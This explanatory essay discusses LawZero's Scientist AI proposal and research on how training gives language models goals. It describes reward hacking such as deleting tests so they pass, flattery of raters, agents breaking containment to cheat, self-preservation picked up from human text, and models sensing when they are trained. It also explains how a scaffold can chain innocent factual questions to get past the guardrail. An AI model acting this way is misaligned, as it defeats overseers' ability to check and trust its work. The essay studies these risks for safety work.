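Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to make a highly capable machine weakly inert. The system would estimate how likely any statement is to be true and have no preference about what happens afterwards. It is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which favours the project, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with \$40 million from philanthropic backers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the plan for Scientist AI in 2025, and in 2026 Bengio's team added detailed training requirements and a mathematical argument for safety.

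In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A system is goal-directed, in their sense, if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A program trained to label pictures as accurately as possible has no such preference, but it would have one if its developers gave one label double weight. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

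Fornasiere and colleagues compare the result to the laws of physics, which make an apple fall no matter who is underneath. A very good simulation of those laws would predict a great deal without preferring anything. The comparison supports the separability claim, that knowledge can exist without desire. But a network, unlike the laws of physics, is trained on human writing, and most of the design deals with what it might pick up during training.

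### From raw text to a guarded answer

The process begins with contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every sentence in it is true. For example, the false sentence "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a true report that Ptolemy wrote something like it. Only direct measurements, the results of running a program, and proven statements go into the data as plain facts. Everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", can be recorded the same way.

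Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained to continue this text would become more likely to write that the Earth is flat. A system trained on the contextualized version would learn more about the people who post this claim, without necessarily coming to agree with them.

Whether a claim is true then becomes something to infer, as one possible explanation of why people made it. Suppose an advertisement says that a phone's battery lasts 20 hours, and you start out 50% confident that it does. If the company would say so with probability 0.95 when it was true and 0.6 when it was false, Bayes' rule puts your new confidence at

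$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.6} \approx 0.61.$$

An independent tester then reports only 12 hours. If testers report this 5% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false, your confidence should fall to about 8%. Both statements stay in the data as accurate records of what somebody wrote, not as facts about the battery.

LawZero wants a neural network, the Predictor, to make judgements like this about any statement. If $D_n$ is the whole set of contextualized records and $P_0$ gives the probabilities before anyone has looked at them, the Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior

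$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

the probability of a statement $y$ given a context $x$ and all the records. Nobody could compute this exactly, so the Predictor's answer, $Q(y \mid x)$, is an approximation. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are about which token comes next, not about whether the sentence is true.

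The Predictor starts from random weights, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people. It keeps no memory of earlier questions. Bengio and colleagues call it "honest" in the limited sense that nothing it might gain affects its estimates. The estimates can still be wrong if the records are poor or the computing time runs out.

Another network, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help with a question. Suppose the question is whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, and the Explainer suggests that the drug blocks a certain enzyme. If the Predictor thinks this is 70% likely, and that the drug has a 90% chance of working if it is true and a 20% chance if it isn't, the combined estimate is

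$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69.$$

For a mathematical conjecture, the helpful suggestion might be a proof sketch. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the Explainer to make misleading or self-serving arguments because the Predictor judges every statement in them. The Explainer's one rule during training is that when someone in the data claims $X$, it must offer "$X$ is true" as a possible explanation, so that the Predictor practices judging facts even in subjects with few direct measurements.

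The Explainer resembles the machine searching for Lena's proof, since it looks for whatever will help answer the question. It probably has a task-bound goal, in which case Scientist AI as a whole isn't strongly inert. LawZero claims disinterest only for the Predictor.

Before anyone sees an answer, ordinary code called the scaffold checks it with a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event $H$. The Predictor estimates how likely $H$ is if the scaffold releases the answer $q$ and how likely it is if the scaffold releases nothing. The scaffold withholds the answer if

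$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release nothing}) \geq \alpha,$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts this at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user finds out. If the chance of harm would otherwise have been 1%, the difference is about 3.7, and the user gets no prediction.

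The guardrail deliberately takes consequences into account, so the full system isn't weakly inert either. The design puts the system's preference in code so that people can read it. The rule also assumes that silence is the safe option, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Silence is often safe when someone asks about toxins, but not when someone asks whether a flood is coming.

### What consequence invariance rules out

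The Predictor is supposed to be disinterested because of how it learns. Consequence invariance means that the downstream effects of a model's outputs never influence how training adjusts the model. This rules out several common methods:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a rater's approval is an effect of the answer.
- Scoring published forecasts by what happened next and adjusting the model to score better.
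- Adjusting the model according to the effects its answers are *expected* to have, even if nobody ever publishes them.
- Training several versions, releasing them, and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best.

Developers may still train the Predictor to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. It can learn that an announcement would start a panic, as long as training never favours it for starting or preventing one. Developers can also record what happened after an announcement and add it to later training data.

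The ban on choosing between released versions may be hard to maintain. People normally judge a forecaster by its record, and a company with two versions of the Predictor would want to know which had done better with real customers. Instead, the company would have to compare them on records that neither could have influenced.

Ordinary pretraining mostly satisfies the requirement, for the same reason that Butlin thinks base models have no goals. Scientist AI differs from an ordinary language model mainly because it learns from contextualized data and doesn't go through reinforcement learning afterwards.

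Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Imagine relabelling the possible futures, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss, without changing the past or any of the prior probabilities. If $\sigma$ is a relabelling like this, a consequence-invariant predictor satisfies

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabelled twin alike. If training favoured predictors that made coins land heads, it would break this rule by favouring them over their twins, which made coins land tails.

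In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor announces a chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 10 by forecasting that a rise is likely whenever the number is below 10 and that a fall is likely whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because swapping up and down turns 5 into −5. If it gives a rise a 60% chance at 5, it has to give a fall a 60% chance at −5, which makes the number more likely to move away from 10.

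But it could still steer the number towards 0, because pushing it there from both sides is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. The definition protects only against preferences between futures that are interchangeable under the prior, and most of the outcomes people worry about have no exact mirror image. For those outcomes, the safety of the design depends on leaving the wrong signals out of training.

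### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a bank is in trouble and its customers read the Predictor's forecasts. If the Predictor announces a risk of a run below 50%, most customers stay calm and the true risk is 20%. If it announces 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true risk is 90%. Either 20% or 90% would therefore be an accurate forecast.

They wouldn't get the same score under log loss, the penalty that developers use in pretraining. For an accurate forecast $p$ of a run, the expected loss is

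$$-p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is about 0.50 when $p$ is 0.2 and 0.33 when $p$ is 0.9. The higher forecast does better because it makes the future easier to predict. If developers published forecasts and trained the model on how they turned out, training would favour causing the run. The model wouldn't need to dislike banks, and every forecast it made could be perfectly calibrated. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

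A forecaster that ignored its own influence would avoid this incentive, but it would mispredict bank runs whenever its announcement affected the outcome. LawZero's solution is to ask the Predictor counterfactual questions, building on earlier work on machines that only answer questions. Someone else picks a value $q$, and the Predictor estimates how likely a run would be if the scaffold announced $q$.

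| If the scaffold announced a risk of | A run would have a probability of | Would the announcement be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | No |
| 20% | 20% | Yes |
| 60% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |

The Predictor gains nothing by making a run more likely, because the question already specifies the announcement. Its best answer is simply what would happen. The scaffold can then look for a forecast that would still be right after everyone had heard it:

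$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid \operatorname{do}(\text{announce } q)).$$

The "do" means that somebody sets the announcement rather than finds out about it. If you read in an old newspaper that forecasters had put the risk at 90%, you would infer that the bank was probably already weak. Setting the forecast to 90% changes only what happens afterwards, not the bank's past accounts.

The scaffold still needs a rule for choosing between 20% and 90%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for instance by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the one closer to 50%, the scaffold would announce 20%. Bengio and colleagues also let the scaffold pick the forecast with the lower risk of harm, which is again 20%. The two rules can give different answers. If the accurate forecasts were 10% and 40%, the first rule would pick 40% and the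 second 10%. Whoever writes the rule is therefore partly deciding whether there will be a run, though other people can at least inspect that decision.

Sometimes no forecast is accurate. Suppose a rescue would cut the bank's true risk from 70% to 30%, and the government rescues the bank only if the announced risk is 50% or more. Every announcement is then wrong by at least 20 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold choose a forecast that misses by about as little as possible, so here it would announce 50%.

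Getting the counterfactual answers right is a harder problem. The records include only the outcomes that followed forecasts people actually made, and perhaps nobody has ever announced a 90% risk for a bank like this one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the data. It isn't known whether what a predictor learns from these cases would apply to a real bank, and Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem.

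A mistake here could be hard to notice. If the Predictor wrongly estimated that a run was 90% likely no matter what forecast was announced, 90% would be the only forecast to pass the scaffold's test. Announcing it would cause the run, and the run would seem to confirm the forecast. This could happen even if the Predictor had no preferences, so consequence invariance does not protect against it.

### The safety bound

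The exact posterior has no preferences, but no real network will match it. Training could produce a Predictor whose errors happen to combine dangerously. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this.

They first fix a harmful event $H$, such as the system copying itself to a server outside human control. A predictor $Q$ is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen amount, $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering anything. They then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, so that the members of each band fit the training target about equally well. The limit depends on two numbers:

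- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any band.

If $\nu_t$ gives the probability of each kind of predictor after $t$ steps of training, the theorem is

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

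The proof starts with the share of dangerous predictors in each band, which is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ before training. Training multiplies that share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, so afterwards it is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. If this holds for every band, it holds for all the bands together. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. But if training could multiply the share by a billion, the limit would be 1, which is true of any probability and so gives no assurance of safety.

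Almost everything therefore depends on how large the two numbers are, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Their argument that both are small assumes that training is consequence-invariant, that people can audit every choice the scaffold makes, that the prior is neutral, and that nobody has selected the data to push the posterior towards a harmful result.

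Even an ideal Predictor might not be safe enough, so they add an assumption that the exact posterior, used behind the guardrail, would keep the total risk below $A_{\text{safe}}$. The guardrail can't ensure this alone because it checks one answer at a time. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and these effects added up. The odds would rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which would turn a one-in-a-million risk into roughly one in 45.

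The theorem is about misalignment in a single Predictor. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, ordinary mistakes due to too little data or computing power, questions that attackers design to fool the system, several Predictors interacting, or agents built around a Predictor. It also measures danger by what can be predicted from the records using the posterior, so it gives no assurance about a hazard that can't be predicted that way.

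### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves, someone who moves at random has a $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$ chance of playing a winning game. Bengio and colleagues later applied the same idea to a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would require the Predictor to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all.

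An obvious objection to the argument from rarity is that networks that play Go well are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training produces them. LawZero answers that Go programs get a reward for winning, whereas nothing in Scientist AI's training rewards harm. This is a good answer to the worry that training would select for dangerous predictors, but it doesn't rule out training favouring them by accident because they share some feature with accurate ones. The argument therefore depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$ as much as on $R_{\text{shell}}$.

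The mistakes may also not be independent. A Predictor that had never learned that flattery can harm people might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one flaw. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affected the training loss. They therefore require a minimum share of the training questions to be about safety, so that a blind spot about flattery would raise the loss noticeably, but this helps only with harms that the designers thought to ask about.

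Researchers could at least test the claim by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. If they found many, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would not be small, but if they found none, the search might still have missed some.

Bengio and colleagues worry that a goal of accuracy could lead to self-preservation, but they reply that training never rewards the Predictor for surviving or gaining resources, and that its lack of memory makes long schemes harder. They also expect a hidden planner to be detectable, either from the Explainer's arguments or from a pattern of errors that raises the loss. But a goal that made no difference during training would be neither rewarded nor removed. For that case, they have to rely on the claim that such goals are unlikely to arise by chance, which is the argument from rarity again.

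This is related to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out. Bengio thinks we could trust a Predictor with enough data and computing power whenever it was confident, although its answers might sometimes leave out information it had learned. He suggests treating its answers as "true", "false" or "unknown", and not taking an action whose safety is unknown. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem isn't fully solved, because a network may contain information that it can't express in words.

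### Whether imitation could bring goals in

The Predictor has to learn from what people write, and people write to get things. Contextualization is supposed to let it learn about those goals without adopting them. If someone writes "I will do anything to stay alive", the data records that this person wrote it, and the Predictor is trained to explain why they wrote it rather than to continue the sentence as if it were the speaker.

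The difference is real but may be smaller than it looks. To predict what people do, the Predictor needs a good model of how they plan and deceive. An audience member at Bengio's talk asked whether this would give it the capacity for agency. Bengio replied that if asked what a person would say, the Predictor will give roughly what an ordinary language model would write, and that people can avoid this by asking only what is true. So contextualization separates questions about what is true from questions about what a person would say, but the network can still imitate a schemer.

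LawZero also needs "X is true" to keep its ordinary meaning. If it gradually came to mean "most experts would say X", it would fit nearly all the records equally well, and the Predictor would be back to reporting what people say. When asked at the talk which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio picked this kind of drift and said he couldn't completely rule it out. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would fail to fit all the measurements, translations and contradictions in the data at once. They propose testing with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what somebody claimed. Cases where the experts turned out to be wrong would be especially useful, but they are far rarer than cases where the experts were right.

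### Whether a disinterested predictor would be good enough

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception unlikely. That may be true across versions of the Predictor, but it doesn't show that the best Predictor would be as capable as an agent that can experiment and learn from reward.

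Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization loses no information, because anyone could recover an ordinary language model's predictions by asking the Predictor how likely each next word is in a given text. The Predictor should therefore, in principle, be able to learn everything a language model learns from the same data. They describe this as an untested engineering requirement. Their accuracy guarantees apply only as data and computing power grow without limit, so a real Predictor could still be confidently wrong about unusual questions.

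The Predictor might also have trouble identifying causes. If people who drink more coffee sleep less, the records may not show whether coffee keeps them awake or tiredness makes them drink it. A researcher can find out by giving some people decaf. The Predictor can learn from experiments that other people have already done, but it has no drive to do new ones. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit the past equally well, the system will average their predictions without testing which theory is right.

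An appendix by Bengio and colleagues, on capability without goal-directedness, deals with the objection that a competitive AI has to be active. They reply that the system can act even if the Predictor doesn't. The scaffold, or a person, can search databases, run simulations and call other programs. They allow this on three conditions:

- Each use of a tool must be meant to improve the answer to the current question.
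- The result must reach the Predictor only as further information, and any new document must go through contextualization first.
- The Predictor must never learn to steer the world through the tools it uses.

A network could learn which tools to use, provided that training counted only how much they improved the estimate.

This improves on tools that can only print a recommendation and wait, because the scaffold could run a thousand searches without anyone's approval. In the case of the alloy, it could query the Predictor for the most informative temperature and have a laboratory test it. But the desire to find out is now in the scaffold, and its designers would have to limit its options, because it could otherwise end up like Lena's machine with internet access. The appendix argues that a system with a disinterested Predictor need not be passive. It doesn't settle whether a system that follows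 these rules could keep up with agents that don't, and it doesn't cover the design of a full agent.

### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Bengio acknowledged that a scaffold could turn a disinterested Predictor into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then carrying out the answer. He argued that the agency would be under human control, and that anyone who did this would know they were taking on the usual risks. People who don't want an agent can avoid asking such questions.

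Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version would need only two restrictions. Users could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave. The second restriction would block asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

The guardrail might not block a program that controlled a chemical plant by asking only about chemistry. The program could ask, "If valve 3 is opened by 10%, will the yield rise?", repeat the question for every valve, make the most promising change and start again. Each question is factual and none mentions an agent, but the program and the Predictor together are an agent whose goal is a higher yield. LawZero's question about the toxin has the same form, and in that case the guardrail prevents the harm. So the guardrail has to recognise when a series of harmless-looking questions is part of a harmful plan, even when people are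 trying to get round it. Anyone who obtains a copy of the Predictor and removes the scaffold also removes the guardrail.

These points limit what a Predictor without preferences would achieve, but they don't refute the claim that it has none. The strongest reason to build one may be LawZero's first planned use for it, which Be Giant describes as checking the actions of other companies' AI systems and blocking those that are too risky. A monitor with no preferences about the outcome would have no reason of its own to cooperate with the agent it was watching, though it would still need to be capable enough to work out what the agent was really planning.

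### Results so far

As of December 2026, LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI, even a small one. Some important parts exist only as specifications. For instance, Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished method. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and that they would test each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components.

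The one experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models. While a model processed one sentence, the researchers blanked out some of its internal activity or added random noise to it, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with between 8 and 32 billion weights could easily tell, and were often right every time. Because developers sometimes blank out internal activity during training, the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This gives some support to the worry that a model could behave differently during training, but the experiment didn't test whether LawZero's method would prevent that.

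A cheaper first test would be to train an existing language model further on contextualized data with LawZero's objective and see whether it became more honest without getting worse at reasoning. Bengio and colleagues mention this as possible evidence for their approach, although the Predictor itself would be trained from scratch. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

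## How training can give a model goals

LawZero's design avoids two parts of ordinary training, imitating people and learning from reward, because Bengio suspects that each gives models goals nobody chose. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* explained this reasoning in September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means it as people do when they say a plant seeks sunlight, that assuming the goal makes the behaviour predictable. This is close to the thin sense of desire.

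### Imitating people who want things

The text that models learn from is full of people's purposes. Suppose a tenant has sent her landlord two polite letters about a broken boiler and been ignored, and a network has to predict her third. It will predict the letter better if it has learned that she wants the boiler fixed and that people get firmer when they are ignored. So although the network has no use for a boiler, it needs some representation of what she wants and how she is likely to pursue it.

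*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story the model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows.

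Predictions become actions when a program runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. Suppose that text reads like the log of a determined engineer hunting for a bug. After a failed fix, the most likely continuation is another attempt, so the model writes one and the program runs it. This repeats until the bug is gone. The system behaves as if it wanted to fix the bug, even though the model has only learned to predict text.

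The same process can reproduce goals that developers don't want. Bengio points out that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing, so a model could pick up these goals even if training never rewarded it for staying switched on.

### How reward favours choosing by results

According to Bengio, rewarding a model for correct answers also teaches it to write out private reasoning first. Developers add "alignment training", which rewards the model for responses that raters approve of, and "agentic training", in which it learns to complete tasks by using software tools or dealing with people.

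This could give a model a goal. Suppose developers train a model to repair broken programs, and a script scores each attempt 1 if the program then passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The model might have a habit of reinstalling the software, which fixes 30% of the programs. Sometimes it might instead read the error message, predict what various changes would do, and make the one most likely to get the tests to pass, which works 80% of the time. The training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. Over thousands of varied programs, that will mostly be the computation that picks changes by their predicted results. If reinstalling had fixed every program in training, the habit would have scored at least as well.

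This computation can also go wrong, because deleting the tests may be the surest way to stop them from failing. Alignment training has a similar problem. Its goal of pleasing the raters is vague, and a flattering answer often scores better than a true one. Bengio expects larger models with longer training to be better at finding actions like these. LawZero tries to prevent this with consequence invariance.

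When training ends, the rewards stop but the weights stay the same. The model keeps computing its actions in the way that earned high rewards during training, just as the chess program keeps playing for checkmate when nobody records its wins.

### How much reward adds to imitation

Reward may mostly bring out behaviour that the model had already learned from text. Developers often include a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives to an output $y$, $r(y)$ the reward for it, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training is then

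$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

Suppose the pretrained model would give up 95% of the time after a failed repair and try something else 5% of the time. Trying something else gets a reward of 1, giving up gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The weight on trying something else becomes $0.05 \times e^5 \approx 7.4$, against 0.95 for giving up, so the trained model tries something else about 89% of the time. Training has made the model much more persistent by increasing the probability of a behavior it had already learned from text.

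*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) concludes that, because of the KL penalty, this kind of training redistributes probability among outputs the pretrained model could already produce. In the example, a strategy that started with a probability of one in a billion would rise only to about one in seven million.

But the conclusion depends on the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ were 0.04, the same formula would raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion strategy to about 99%. In a real training run, the model would first have to produce that strategy by chance, since the algorithm can only strengthen outputs that the model has produced. Marks and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. In one experiment, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data. In another, small models seemed to learn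 to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

### Whether the goals belong to a character

Marks and colleagues suggest thinking of a pretrained model as an author. If the author writes a story about a character, David, who wants a job, the author needn't want anything of the kind. Developers then train the model to write one character especially well, the helpful Assistant that users talk to, and on this reading the goals belong to that character.

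They are unsure how far the comparison goes. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. People in the field call this creature a "shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. There are also possibilities in between. For example, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to switch characters until it found one that a user liked. The system as a whole would then pursue longer conversations, even if none of the characters wanted them.

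The author reading explains some odd behaviour well. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips". It is hard to think of any training at Anthropic that would reward this, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The model seems to have picked the sort of secret a fictional AI would have, so such a confession is poor evidence that a model has the goal.

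The results of a coin-toss test are harder to explain. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose when it can, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

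The user, not the Assistant, was speaking here, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own lines. This counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view, though an author who was fond of the Assistant might also write a story in which the coin came up heads. In most other text outside conversations, the trained models behave much like base models. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of it.

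Reward can produce goals without characters to borrow from. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go from random weights, with no human games to copy. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more reward training could weaken their account of language models, although they saw no sign of this in 2025, when developers greatly increased such training. Heavy reward training might instead distort the existing character without replacing it, a possibility from the scenario *AI 2027* that a commenter mentions on the LessWrong copy of *the persona selection model*.

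If the operating-system view is right, the model could be strongly inert while the Assistant had goals, much as the agent in Smallville wanted a party when its language model may have wanted nothing. This would hardly help someone whose agent resisted being switched off, because the program would still run the character's commands. But developers would then need to change only the character, without worrying about separate goals in the model.

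### Competence with the wrong target

Even when the reward is exactly right, training can produce a different goal from the one developers meant. The standard demonstration used small game-playing networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

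The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its competence carried over to the new levels, but it was pursuing something that had only coincided with the coin in training, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. If the agent had got stuck instead, it would have lost its competence, which is usually less dangerous because an incompetent agent can't get very far with the wrong goal.

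The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

The agent's exact goal is harder to identify, because its two parts had learned different targets, neither of which was the coin. The critic, which estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor, which chose moves, sent the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent got there.

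In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization entirely by behaviour, and state that a model needs no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue one. In one example, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten sums that each contained two unknown quantities. The correct response was to ask for both values and then answer. When they followed these with 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering, but copying the pattern of the examples would produce the same result. Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out whether it chooses actions for their effects.

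### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward over 250 million steps. Its designers hadn't given it a planning procedure or an explicit model of how the game works.

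Bush and colleagues would count the agent as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on those evaluations. They trained simple probes on the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

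These predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent seemed to drop routes that led to dead ends. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plans they decoded improved while it waited.

This could still have been a by-product of some other way of choosing moves, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. The agent normally took the short way. They then altered its internal activity to represent a plan to go the long way. Depending on which of its three layers they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56–81%. Random edits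 of similar size had the same effect in 28–34% and 4–32% of levels, respectively.

This is good evidence that the agent chose its moves for their predicted effects. It wasn't strongly inert. Since it started from random weights, reward must have produced the planning without help from human text. But its goal was task-bound, like the chess program's. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent playing a version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, though they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

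### Rhymes chosen in advance

Poems are a good place to look for planning in language models, because a poet often has the rhyme in mind before writing the rest of the line. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word affected the middle of the line as well as the end. In 25 other poems, they inserted an ending of their own into the model's internal activity, and the model used it 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

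Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for this kind of planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later, and it must shape the words in between to lead up to it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model must already represent "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing the representation of the planned word made the models worse at these cases, and strengthening it made them much better.

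The same models did little planning when writing rhyming couplets. Near the end of the second line, they used the end of the first to determine the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models use a different rhyme, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which had 1 billion weights. They could usually make a model use a different rhyme by altering its activity at one point near the end of the first line. This would also work on a model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment by looking back at the first line, so it is limited evidence of planning. In a better test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more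 often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards it.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as using a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, more clearly in larger models. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, causally relied on that information. A network can therefore represent a coming rhyme without using that representation to produce it.

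Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning in base models as well as in models with further training, which suggests that imitation alone can produce some planning. The words of a human poem lead up to its rhymes, so a network that guesses the rhyme can predict those words better. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning adds more pressure to plan. A model that mistakenly writes "a" during reinforcement learning has to continue from that mistake, which it never has to do in pretraining.

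### A language model on a grid

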